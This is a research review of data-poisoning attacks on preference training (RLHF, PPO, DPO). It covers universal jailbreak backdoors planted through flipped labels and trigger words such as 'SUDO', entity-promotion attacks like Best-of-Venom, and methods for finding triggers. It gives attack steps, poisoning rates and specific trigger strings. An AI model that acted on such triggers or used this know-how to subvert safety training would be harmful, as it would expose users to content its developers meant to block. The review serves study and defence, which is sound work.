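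Flipping a small subset of the highest-ranked pairs substantially lowered the reward models' safety scores but barely affected their scores for ordinary chat. Before the attack, the two models had scored 92.3% and 94.9% on safety. A developer who checked only the chat scores would probably miss the damage.

### Why one percentage is not enough

The table lists the main results for attacks without triggers. The success rate for promotion and demotion is the share of other outcomes that end up ranked below a promoted target or above a demoted one.

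| Study | Model | Data | Labels flipped | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Four models, up to 7B | Four preference datasets | 30%, random | General damage | 79% to 95% of clean accuracy remains |
| Gao and colleagues | T5-Large, DPO | Summaries and conversations | 45%, random | General damage | Still beats the starting model |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-3-1.7B | Summaries and conversations | 40%, random | General damage | Win rate falls by 10 to 20 points |
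| *Aligning to Illusions* | DeBERTa, Gemma-2-2B | HH-RLHF | 16% and 33%, random | General damage | Average lead halves |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | 0.3%, chosen | Promote or demote one answer | 100% success |
| Wu and colleagues | Neural network | Amazon reviews | 1%, then 5%, chosen | Promote or demote one review | 60% to 70%, then 100% success |
| Wu and colleagues | Neural network | Hopper robot | 10%, chosen | Promote one movement | About 90% success |
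| Wu and colleagues | Neural network | Reacher and Walker robots | 10%, chosen | Promote one movement | Just over 50% success |
| Wu and colleagues | Neural network | Atari games | 5%, chosen | Promote one sequence of play | Nearly 50% success |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, PPO | PKU-SafeRLHF | 1%, chosen | Longer answers | Most answers no longer |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, PPO | PKU-SafeRLHF | 5%, chosen | Longer answers | Answers 36% longer |

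The two attacks on LLaMA-7B used versions of the same dataset, but Wu and colleagues needed about 90 flips to promote one answer, while the attack that targeted length needed almost 10,000. Only some pairs contain answers like that one, but nearly every pair contains some evidence about length.

The number of flips needed also depends on the attacker's goal. An attack that moves the worst answer to the middle of the ranking fails if the attacker wanted it at the top, but it may be enough to get a mediocre product recommended. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), the attacker has a fixed number of flips and wants to push a DPO model to an opposite target. Because those flips may not be enough, the attacker also considers weaker targets, down to a tenth of the original distance.

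The percentage of labels flipped also doesn't show which labels an attacker can reach. If 40 annotators had equal shares, each would control more than eight times as many labels as Wu and colleagues flipped. But if the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K were assigned at random, one annotator would have received only about two of the 90 pairs they chose to flip, and would have had to find other useful pairs or recruit other annotators.

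## How can flipped preferences plant a universal jailbreak?

An annotator who both writes prompts and judges answers can create useful pairs for an attack instead of waiting for them to turn up. They can end each prompt with the same unusual word and mark the more harmful answer as better. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) found that about two thousand such pairs can give a language model a backdoor, so that it ignores its safety training when a prompt ends with that word.

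A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Attackers usually have to search for one. A universal jailbreak backdoor is a planted trigger that works on any harmful request, so the attacker only has to add it to the prompt. Rando and Tramèr mostly used the trigger "SUDO", named after the command that gives a user administrator rights on many computers.

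### Writing the prompt and choosing the worse answer

The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker, one of the developer's annotators, writes a harmful request and puts the trigger at the end.
2. A language model without safety training writes two answers.
3. The attacker marks the more harmful answer as the better one.
4. The developer trains a reward model on everyone's pairs, then uses the same prompts for PPO.

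The attacker cannot intervene once PPO begins. The attack works only if the reward model gives harmful answers high scores when the trigger is present and PPO then trains the language model to write such answers.

This attack is data injection with a false label, although the attacker cannot write the answers. The false label is essential because an honest label on a triggered prompt would only teach the model to refuse as usual. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes, by contrast, worked with correct labels.

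Rando and Tramèr could not afford to hire annotators, so they altered existing data. They used the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has about 42,500 training pairs. In a random subset of these pairs, they added the trigger to the end of the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then ran supervised fine-tuning on LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using the preferred answers, including those in the poisoned pairs. Each fine-tuned model was the starting point for a reward model and for PPO.

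### The reward model learns the trigger from 212 pairs

The trigger is part of the prompt, so it accompanies both answers, and any extra points for triggered prompts would cancel out without helping the reward model fit the false labels. It has to learn that harmlessness counts in the opposite direction when the trigger is present. With a single feature for harmlessness, the score would look like this:

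r = w · h + v · h · t

Here h is 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one, and t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger. Honest pairs all have t = 0, so they determine w and have no influence on v. If honest annotators prefer the harmless answer 80% of the time, w is 1.39. On triggered prompts the reversed labels favour the harmful answer 80% of the time, so w + v is −1.39 and v is −2.77. In this simple model, the number of poisoned pairs hardly matters, because no honest pair contains the trigger. The same is true of rare words in a spam filter. A real language model has to learn to recognise the combination of trigger and harmfulness, which presumably takes more examples.

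Rando and Tramèr tested each reward model on the same roughly 2,200 pairs with and without the trigger. The table shows each model's accuracy, counting the safer answer as correct in both cases.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs (approximate) | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
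| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,275 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 2,125 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,250 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The paper's introduction says that 0.5% poisoning lowers accuracy from 75% to 44%, which matches the average of the two model sizes.

An accuracy of 28% is close to the worst possible result for the developer. The 7B model scores 73% on ordinary prompts, so it would score about 27% if the trigger reversed every one of its choices. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, accuracy with the trigger had already fallen two thirds of the way from 73% to 27%. At 5% it had fallen almost all the way, so more poison could have little further effect. The smallest attack that Rando and Tramèr tried used 212 pairs, and an even smaller one might have had some effect.

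Clean accuracy stayed within two points of its original level throughout, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary prompts would see no sign of the attack.

The attacker did not need to choose the pairs carefully. Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness, according to a clean reward model, and poisoning only conversations about murder. At a 3% poisoning rate, both strategies worked better than random choice, lowering the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts to 29.0% and 30.2% respectively, compared with 38.2%. At 0.5% both worked less well than random choice, and from 4% upwards there was little difference. The test prompts covered every kind of harm, so in the murder-only attack the reward model learned a general reversal from one topic.

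The choice of trigger also mattered little. Six other strings, ranging from a single dollar sign to "SuperGodModeActivated", gave similar results in 7B reward models.

### PPO needs ten times as much poison

To test the finished language models, Rando and Tramèr ran each of 224 prompts with and without the trigger. A clean 7B reward model then scored the answers. They removed the trigger from the prompts before scoring, so any difference in scores came from the answers.

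PPO with a clean reward model made both language models much safer, and adding "SUDO" to their prompts had no effect. With poisoned data, the backdoor appeared at a poisoning rate of 5% for both model sizes and grew stronger at 10%. It did not appear at 4%, although the 7B reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts was already down to 30.4% at that rate.

The 5% threshold applied to a single pass through the prompts. With two passes, 3% was enough, though the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. It was also enough when all the poisoned pairs were about murder. That backdoor worked well on related requests but poorly on other kinds of harm, even though the murder-only reward model had reversed its scores for all kinds. Training for helpfulness as well as harmlessness made no difference at 3%.

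These thresholds are approximate because Rando and Tramèr tried only a few poisoning rates and judged success by how far the answers' scores fell, rather than by how many requests the model complied with.

Rando and Tramèr also report that the average score on prompts without the trigger did not fall, but that score measures harmlessness, and a useless answer can be harmless. In the paper's sample conversations, both models poisoned at 10% answered several harmful requests without the trigger with only an ellipsis, which users would notice. The clean models also gave poor answers, sometimes replying only "Sorry, what?" Rando and Tramèr call their training process brittle and say that some of their models still produced poor text.

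Rando and Tramèr conclude from the two-pass test that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of times the model is trained on a poisoned prompt. Two passes at 3% meant training on triggered prompts about 2,550 times, against 2,125 for one pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. But the second pass repeated the same prompts, which is not equivalent to adding new ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that roughly the same number of poisoned samples sufficed however large the dataset was, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Rando and Tramèr kept their dataset at one size, so their results don't show whether an attacker would need ten times as many poisoned pairs against a developer with ten times as many preference pairs.

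### Why does the reward model fall first?

Rando and Tramèr expected preference training to be harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning, because the attacker cannot write the answers the model learns from and, in PPO, does not label them either.

They suggest that a higher poisoning rate helps the attacker during PPO by making the reward model more confident in its wrong scores and by adding prompts that contain the trigger, on which the language model can learn that harmful answers earn high rewards.

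The reward model's confidence matters because training penalises moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model complies with 1% of triggered requests, and β, the strength of the penalty, is 0.3. If the poisoned reward model scores compliance half a point above refusal, the model that best satisfies the penalised objective complies only 5% of the time. If the gap is two points, it complies 89% of the time. The reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts is the same in both cases, since it ranks the harmful answer first either way.

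The number of triggered prompts matters because PPO can only reinforce answers that the language model writes. At a poisoning rate of 5%, this model would be given about 2,125 triggered prompts in one pass and would initially comply with about 21 of them. At 0.5% it would initially comply with about two, so PPO would have very few compliant answers to reinforce.

The murder-only experiment fits this explanation. The reward model would have rewarded harmful answers on any topic, but during PPO the trigger appeared only in conversations about murder, and the language model learned to misbehave mostly on that topic. Still, raising the poisoning rate changed both the reward model and the PPO prompts, so the experiments cannot separate the two effects.

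A model can also learn a false preference without reliably acting on it, and this happens with DPO as well as PPO. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a Qwen model trained with DPO came to favour the attacker's answer in 99.6% of the poisoned pairs but produced the intended kind of answer for only 7% of new prompts containing the trigger.

Rando and Tramèr also hypothesize that RLHF may resist poisoning because it tolerates the noisy labels produced by annotators who often disagree. This hypothesis is less convincing, because half a percent of false labels was enough to corrupt the reward model, and the resistance appeared only in PPO, which uses no labels.

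### How realistic was the attack?

A poisoning rate of 5% is a lot for one annotator. If 40 annotators had labelled Anthropic's harmlessness data in equal shares, two of them would have had to poison all their work to reach that rate. The 212 pairs that corrupted the reward model would have been only about a fifth of one annotator's work. Rando and Tramèr say 5% might be impractical.

The simulation also assumes that the developer uses the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO. Rando and Tramèr call this assumption crucial and point out that Anthropic did reuse its prompts. If the developer collected new prompts for PPO, they would not contain the trigger, and the language model could not learn what the trigger does. The attacker would then need another way to get triggered prompts into the training data, perhaps by sending them to the chatbot as an ordinary user.

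They also assume that nobody checks the labels. Harmful text alone would not give the attacker away, because this kind of dataset exists to collect harmful requests and bad answers. But someone who counted the last words of the prompts would probably notice about 2,000 that end in "SUDO". The process was also easier to attack because a single annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the answers to it.

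When Anthropic collected the data, its annotators had a slightly different task from the one in the simulation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the company asked them to provoke harmful answers and then choose the more harmful one. A dishonest annotator would therefore have had to choose the safer answer whenever the trigger was present. Anthropic also left out comparisons in which the annotator expressed only the weakest preference, so the attacker would have had to claim a stronger one, but neither requirement would be much of an obstacle.

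The effect of the answers is harder to judge. They came from Anthropic's models, not from the LLaMA-2 models under attack, and Rando and Tramèr could not write prompts to suit their purpose. Many random pairs probably taught the reward model very little. For example, one of the HH-RLHF pairs that later researchers poisoned in the same way begins with a question about ambushing a politician. Neither answer offers any help, so reversing the label teaches the reward model almost nothing about compliance. A real attacker could write requests designed to get at least one harmful answer. But if a developer collects preferences in several rounds, the answers in later rounds will come from a model that is already fairly safe, and an attacker who gets two refusals has no harmful answer to choose.

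### Newer models and poisoned examples

Few researchers have tried to repeat the PPO experiment on newer models. The most informative attempt is *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It kept Anthropic's harmlessness data and the same kind of flip, but used an ordinary sentence as the trigger, "I need an honest answer, no games."

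The attack failed when it poisoned only the preference data. Even with 5% of pairs flipped, the finished models almost never complied with triggered requests. This seems to contradict Rando and Tramèr, whose backdoor appeared at that rate.

The most likely reason is that Rando and Tramèr also included the poisoned pairs in the earlier supervised fine-tuning, so their models had already been trained on harmful answers that followed the trigger. They say in a footnote that they did this for simplicity and that the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data, but they give no figures for the attack with clean data.

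Sanderson and colleagues tested the combination directly. Their fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of refusals. They added the trigger to some of these examples and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. The table shows the results for their larger models.

| Poisoned refusal examples | Flipped preference pairs | After fine-tuning | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about 90) | None | Complies with over 90% of triggered requests | Almost never complies |
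| None | 5% | No backdoor | Almost never complies |
| 2% (about 90) | 5% | Complies with over 90% of triggered requests | Often complies |

The backdoor survived PPO with a poisoned reward model, but PPO with a clean one appeared to remove it. In Llama-3 8B, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples, or about 22 of them, was enough to make answers to triggered prompts clearly more harmful when 5% of the preference pairs were also flipped. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, resisted the combined attack even with 10% of pairs flipped, although small models are usually expected to be more vulnerable. However, the paper also attributes one of its charts of successful attacks to Qwen3 1.7B, so one of the two statements must be a mistake.

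One possible explanation for the need for both kinds of poison is that PPO can only reinforce what the language model already writes. These models had learned from thousands of refusals before PPO began, so without poisoned examples they would rarely have produced a harmful answer for the corrupted reward model to reward. Rando and Tramèr's models had much lower harmlessness scores before PPO than after it, which suggests they still gave harmful answers fairly often when PPO began. This explanation is uncertain because the two experiments also differed in the trigger, the penalty and the way PPO updated the model.

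The new results also weaken one of Rando and Tramèr's conclusions. They had trained 7B models with supervised fine-tuning alone, on the datasets with 5% and 10% poisoned, and the trigger did not work on new prompts. They concluded that reinforcement learning is what makes the backdoor universal. But Sanderson and colleagues obtained a backdoor that worked on over 90% of new harmful requests from about 90 supervised examples. Their poisoned examples paired blunt requests with fully harmful answers, whereas the rejected answers in Anthropic's data are often mild or evasive. Supervised training may have failed for Rando and Tramèr because of the examples, not the method. However, Sanderson and colleagues' test of generality was easier because the new requests came from the same collection as the poisoned ones.

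Other recent attacks target training methods other than PPO. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, also use triggers and flipped preferences, but they attack DPO and use a wide range of angry phrases instead of one fixed string. Flipped preferences can't affect training with verifiable rewards, but poisoned prompts can. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a jailbreak trigger in several models with just 200 poisoned prompts, written so that the model could earn its reward for a mathematics or programming problem only if it also answered a harmful request.

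### A competition to find the triggers

A developer who suspects a backdoor may not know the trigger. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition, run by Rando, Tramèr and others, to test whether anyone could find such triggers. The organizers trained five LLaMA-2 7B models, each with a different trigger, and poisoned 25% of the preference pairs to make the backdoors strong. Entrants received the models, a clean reward model and the unpoisoned training data. For each model, they had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible.

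Trying every string was infeasible because LLaMA-2 has about 32,000 tokens, which gives more than 10²² strings of five tokens alone. A month before the deadline, the organisers gave the hint that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

The two best entries relied on the same observation about embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in a language model and change during training. All five models had started from the same LLaMA-2 model, and each had been trained unusually often on text containing its own trigger, so the embeddings of that trigger's tokens should have changed more in that model than in the other four.

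The winning team, TML, compared each model with the other four and kept only the tokens that had moved a lot in every comparison. This left 33 to 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. TML then started from a random string, replaced one token at a time, and kept each change that made the answers more harmful. For two models that tended to refuse in nearly the same words, the team also calculated which tokens would make that refusal less likely.

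Krystof Mitka, who came second, also began with the embeddings but guessed some of the tokens. In one model only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, so he guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which lacked only the real trigger's final exclamation mark. He found another trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly.

The third team, Cod, searched for strings that made the first few words of a harmful answer more likely, without comparing the models. It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combined and altered the five best strings. Measuring this likelihood is much quicker than generating and scoring full answers.

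The table gives the average score of each model's answers on a private set of about 2,300 prompts. Lower scores mean more harmful answers.

| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger added | Best entry | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | TML |
| A string of digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | TML |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | TML |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | TML |
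| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 | Mitka |

Summed across all five models, the scores were −37.7 for the planted triggers, −33.4 for TML, −29.7 for Mitka and −20.4 for Cod. The other nine entries did worse, and several had almost no effect.

TML's string for the apple juice model did more harm than the real trigger and shared no tokens with it. An attacker could use such a string, but a developer who found it still wouldn't know which prompts in the training data were poisoned. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) used the five models to study how to tell planted triggers from other strings that break a model's safety training.

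The competition made the search easier than it would be in practice. A developer with one suspicious model will rarely have four others that differ mainly in their triggers. The poisoning rate was also five times what Rando and Tramèr had found sufficient, and a rarer trigger would probably leave fainter traces in the embeddings. Rando and colleagues list both points as open problems.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) have since dealt with part of this in *ToxScreen*. They built about 800 backdoored models, varying the poisoning method and rate, and searched for the triggers without a clean model for comparison. Gradient-based methods failed to recover the triggers. A much simpler method, which tries candidate tokens and ranks them by how often they produce the bad behaviour, succeeded wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the searcher must know what kind of bad behaviour to look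 for.

No method found every backdoor. But Hughes and colleagues noticed that it is unusual for many different strings to jailbreak a model, so a search that finds such strings but misses the trigger can still give a developer reason to distrust the model.

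## Does a corrupted reward model corrupt the language model?

A corrupted reward model can corrupt the language model, but only by reinforcing answers that the language model already sometimes writes. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the preference pairs to pass a backdoor to the language model through PPO, ten times the rate that had corrupted their reward model. Attacks have been easier when attackers could also teach the language model the answers they wanted beforehand, or when the developer used DPO.

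### Writing the answer and scoring it

Suppose a model has two possible answers to a prompt. It gives the one the attacker wants with probability p. The reward model scores that answer r₁ and the other one r₀, so the average reward is p · r₁ + (1 − p) · r₀. Reinforcement learning pushes up the odds of the wanted answer according to how much the average reward would gain. For a small increase in the logarithm of those odds, the gain is proportional to:

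p · (1 − p) · (r₁ − r₀)

The reward model determines the gap in scores, and the language model determines p · (1 − p), where p is the probability that it gives the wanted answer. If it gives that answer half the time, p · (1 − p) is 0.25. If it gives that answer 1% of the time, p · (1 − p) is 0.0099, and the same gap in scores pushes the model about 1/25 as hard. If it never gives that answer, the score makes no difference. PPO's real updates are more complicated, and the formula leaves out the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

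An attacker who can write prompts can raise p directly. The attackers in *LLM Hypnosis* do this by telling the model to flip a coin and give the false claim on heads. The model has to make the claim often enough for the attacker to reward it, but not every time, because then training could not make it more frequent. *LLM Hypnosis* tested the coin prompt on GPT-5 and two 7-billion-parameter models, and GPT-5 gave a roughly balanced mix of true and false answers.

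### Praise for Coca-Cola, criticism of Shell

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) followed an attack through both stages of training. The attacker wants a language model to mention a particular entity in a particular tone, for instance to advertise a product or criticize a competitor. The attack has no trigger, so it should affect answers to ordinary prompts. The researchers chose six entities (Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell) and tested praise and criticism of each on two datasets, for a total of 24 cases.

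The attack is data injection. The researchers took preferred answers from the original data and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, write similar ones that mentioned the entity in the wanted tone. If the attacker wants praise for Coca-Cola, the new pairs are of three kinds:

1. An answer that praises Coca-Cola beats the answer that annotators originally rejected.
2. An answer that praises Coca-Cola beats one that criticises it.
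3. The originally rejected answer beats one that criticises Coca-Cola.

They added 2,000 such pairs to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, or 4.6% of its original size, and 3,500 to the Stanford Human Preferences data, or 1%. They also added the answers with the wanted tone to the supervised fine-tuning data, where these answers made up 2.3% and 5.1%, respectively.

Many of the labels may match what people would prefer. In the first kind of pair, the winner is a reworked version of an answer that people liked and the loser is one they didn't. A clean reward model scored the winner higher in 58% of these pairs on HH-RLHF and 80% on the Stanford data. The attack is closer to the dictionary attack on SpamBayes than to a label flip, in that much of the harm comes from the text the attacker wrote.

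The researchers measured the damage by comparing the poisoned answers with the originally preferred ones, a pairing absent from the reward model's training data. The table shows how often each reward model scored the poisoned answer higher, averaged over the six entities. Ordinary accuracy is accuracy on clean test pairs.

| Dataset and reward model | Ordinary accuracy | Poisoned answer wins: praise | Poisoned answer wins: criticism | Poisoned answer wins: average |
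|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, clean | 71.8% | 30.5% | 13.9% | 22.2% |
| HH-RLHF, poisoned | 71.8% | 95.2% | 80.4% | 87.8% |
| Stanford, clean | 72.6% | 62.1% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Stanford, poisoned | 72.7% | 91.2% | 88.5% | 89.8% |

The HH-RLHF result is more impressive. On the Stanford data, the clean reward model already scored the poisoned answers higher, probably because PaLM 2 writes better than the average Reddit commenter, so the attack had less to change.

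The language model was FLAN-T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained it with three rounds of best-of-N. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it further on the selected answers. They counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted became more common from round to round and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers at the end.

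By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. In the attacks meant to produce praise, the final model mentioned the entity favourably in at least 95% of its top-ranked answers for all six entities on HH-RLHF and for four of the six on the Stanford data. Such a model would praise Pfizer, for example, in reply to almost any prompt, and its users would notice. Baumgärtner and colleagues concede that the attack can be too aggressive, and suggest that a real attacker might want the entity mentioned only in reply to suitable prompts.

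### How best-of-N multiplies a rare answer

A rough calculation shows how a few mentions can become so many. If 1% of the model's answers mention the entity in the tone the attacker wants, a set of 32 answers contains at least one such answer about 28% of the time. To be kept, that answer has to beat the 31 others, which is much harder than beating one.

The chance that a poisoned answer beats all 31 rivals depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores of poisoned and ordinary answers follow bell curves of the same width, a poisoned answer that beats one ordinary answer 88% of the time would beat 31 of them about 36% of the time. If it beats one only 22% of the time, as under the clean HH-RLHF reward model, it would beat all 31 about 0.2% of the time. So if 1% of the samples were poisoned, the poisoned reward model would raise their share to about 11% of the kept answers, while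 the clean one would cut it to less than 0.1%. If the language model learned to reproduce the 11% share, a second round with the poisoned reward model would raise it above half.

In this idealised case, any preference above 50% makes the mentions more common, but the real attacks needed a stronger one. All but one failed when the reward model preferred the poisoned answer less than 82.8% of the time. The exception was criticism of Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF, where the reward model preferred the poisoned answer 71.4% of the time and the final model still produced the wanted criticism on 11.2% of prompts. The researchers ran only three rounds and suggest that with more, attacks might succeed even when the reward model's preference is weaker, which fits the calculation.

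They also measured the share of the language model's answers that mentioned the entity in the intended tone before the first best-of-N round. The attack succeeded whenever that share was above 5.3%. At 5.3%, a set of 32 answers contains at least one such answer about 82% of the time, so the reward model can usually select one.

The 82.8% threshold is nearly a minimum, while the 5.3% threshold was always enough but may not have been necessary. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a language model that already mentions the entity more than 5.3% of the time. Their data can't establish this, because they poisoned both stages in all 24 cases. The figures might also differ with another language model or number of samples.

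One experiment comes close to separating the stages. The researchers had a clean reward model choose among answers written by the poisoned language models. After supervised fine-tuning and after one round, it picked few answers that mentioned the target entity, although such answers were available and the poisoned reward model favoured them. It picked many only once most of the answers mentioned the entity. The researchers didn't retrain the language model on the clean reward model's picks, but if they had, the mentions would probably have disappeared early. Sanderson and colleagues saw something similar with PPO, where clean preference training suppressed a backdoor introduced during fine-tuning.

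### Why was criticism harder to plant?

Five of the six failed attacks tried to elicit criticism, and each of those five ended with the wanted mention in at most 3% of answers. No criticism attack reached 95%, a rate that praise attacks often reached.

On HH-RLHF, the reward model partly explains why criticism attacks failed. Before poisoning, it preferred criticism to the original answer only 14% of the time, a lower starting point than for praise. After poisoning, its preference for criticism never became as strong as the preference for praise that the praise attack produced. But on the Stanford data, the clean reward model slightly preferred criticism to praise, and criticism attacks against Coca-Cola, Planned Parenthood and Shell still failed. The language model may have been unlikely to write such criticism, since an attack on an oil company is harder to fit into an answer about picnics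 than a recommendation for a soft drink.

Other researchers have found the opposite asymmetry. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), DPO was ineffective at making a model more positive about a topic but did better at making it more negative. The paper conjectures that the model's answers were fairly positive to begin with, so there was little difference between the chosen and rejected answers for DPO to learn. The two results don't really conflict, because they measure different things. Best-of-Venom counts how often the model mentions an entity, which can increase even when its answers are already positive. The 2026 paper measures how much the tone changes, and there is little room for already positive answers to become more positive.

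### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

With DPO, the language model doesn't have to write the attacker's answer during training, because the preference pair already contains it. An attack on DPO therefore avoids one of the obstacles to corrupting a language model through a poisoned reward model.

Learning a preference doesn't guarantee that the model will ever give the preferred answer. Suppose training makes the chosen answer ten times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The model has learned the preference, but a chosen answer that started at one in a million has only reached one in 100,000. This may be why the model in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* learned nearly all the poisoned preferences but seldom acted on them.

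In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues repeated Rando and Tramèr's attack with DPO on the same harmlessness data. They report that the attack succeeds against DPO with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, or about 212, compared with at least 4% for PPO.

The 0.5% figure applies only if the attacker carefully chooses which pairs to poison. The attacker first trains a model on the clean data, then uses the difference inside the DPO loss to measure how strongly that model has come to favour the chosen answer in each pair. The attacker then poisons the pairs with the largest differences. The table shows how GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's answers to triggered prompts, from 1 to 5, after two and five passes through the data.

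| Pairs poisoned | Random pairs, two passes | Chosen pairs, two passes | Random pairs, five passes | Chosen pairs, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five passes, poisoning a well-chosen 0.5% of the pairs did as much harm as poisoning a random 4%. After two passes, the same 0.5% did hardly any harm. Poisoning 1% or less at random had no visible effect, however long the training lasted.

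So the headline comparison is uneven, because the DPO attack used chosen pairs and five passes, while the PPO attack used random pairs and one pass. With a second pass, Rando and Tramèr had got their backdoor working at a 3% poisoning rate. Pathmanathan and colleagues state that DPO was no more vulnerable than PPO when the pairs were random, since attacks on both methods succeeded at around 4% to 5%. They did find that careful selection made attacks on DPO more effective. Similar selection had brought Rando and Tramèr no consistent benefit, and Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages make it less useful.

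An ordinary annotator would struggle to carry out the selective attack because it requires the full dataset and a copy of the model. The best pairs to flip also depend on the model. When each model's pairs were ranked, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had 22% of their top 0.5% in common, while Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. The attack was far weaker without a trigger. Even with chosen pairs, an attacker then had to flip about 25% of the data to match the effect of flipping 50% at random.

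Sanderson and colleagues compared DPO and PPO more fairly, using the same data, with the same trigger and random pairs. When they flipped 1.5% of the preference pairs under DPO, their smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, complied with 92.8% of triggered requests. At 2%, it complied with all of them. Under PPO, flipping 5% of the pairs had almost no effect by itself. This is decent evidence that DPO is easier to poison, despite the theory about distant targets.

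Poisoned fine-tuning data also helped the attack on DPO, although it wasn't essential. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs was enough for complete compliance. Sanderson and colleagues treat this as the same amount of poisoning as 1.5% of the preference pairs, but the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. The attack split across both datasets used about 22 refusal examples and 425 pairs, while the attack on DPO alone used about 640 pairs, so the split attack was stronger and needed fewer poisoned examples.

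The backdoor planted through DPO was also harder to remove. When the researchers ran DPO and then PPO on Llama-3 8B, a clean DPO stage largely suppressed the backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning, and a poisoned reward model didn't restore it. But a backdoor planted during DPO persisted into PPO when the reward model was also poisoned.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) applied Rando and Tramèr's attack to DPO and three of its many related methods, and questioned the robustness of all four. Identity preference optimization (IPO) aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of widening it indefinitely. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers marked good or bad. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning.

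### Twenty-two models and eight attacks

Most of these experiments used a handful of models with about 7 billion parameters. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, against eight attacks. They trained the models with DPO and left the supervised fine-tuning data clean. The usual trigger was the sentence "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt.

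Four of the attacks insert content. For these, the researchers poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF by having GPT-4o-mini add a mention of Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration to the preferred answer. The other four attacks lower the quality of the answers. These use UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. The researchers poisoned 5% of it by reversing the preference between paired answers on one of the four criteria.

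The table covers the model families with more than one size. The figures for inserted content are the rise, in percentage points, in the share of triggered answers that mention the target. The figures for lower quality are the drop in a reward model's score, scaled so that the full range is 100. Each figure is an average over four attacks.

| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Inserted content | Lower quality |
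|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78, 54 | 16, 23, 27, 28, 31, 33 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4, 14 | 37, 82 | 24, 29 |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13 | 67, 12 | 20, 24 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 10, 15 | 13, 17 |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 11, 9 | 20, 25 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6, 9 | 2, 1 | 24, 27 |

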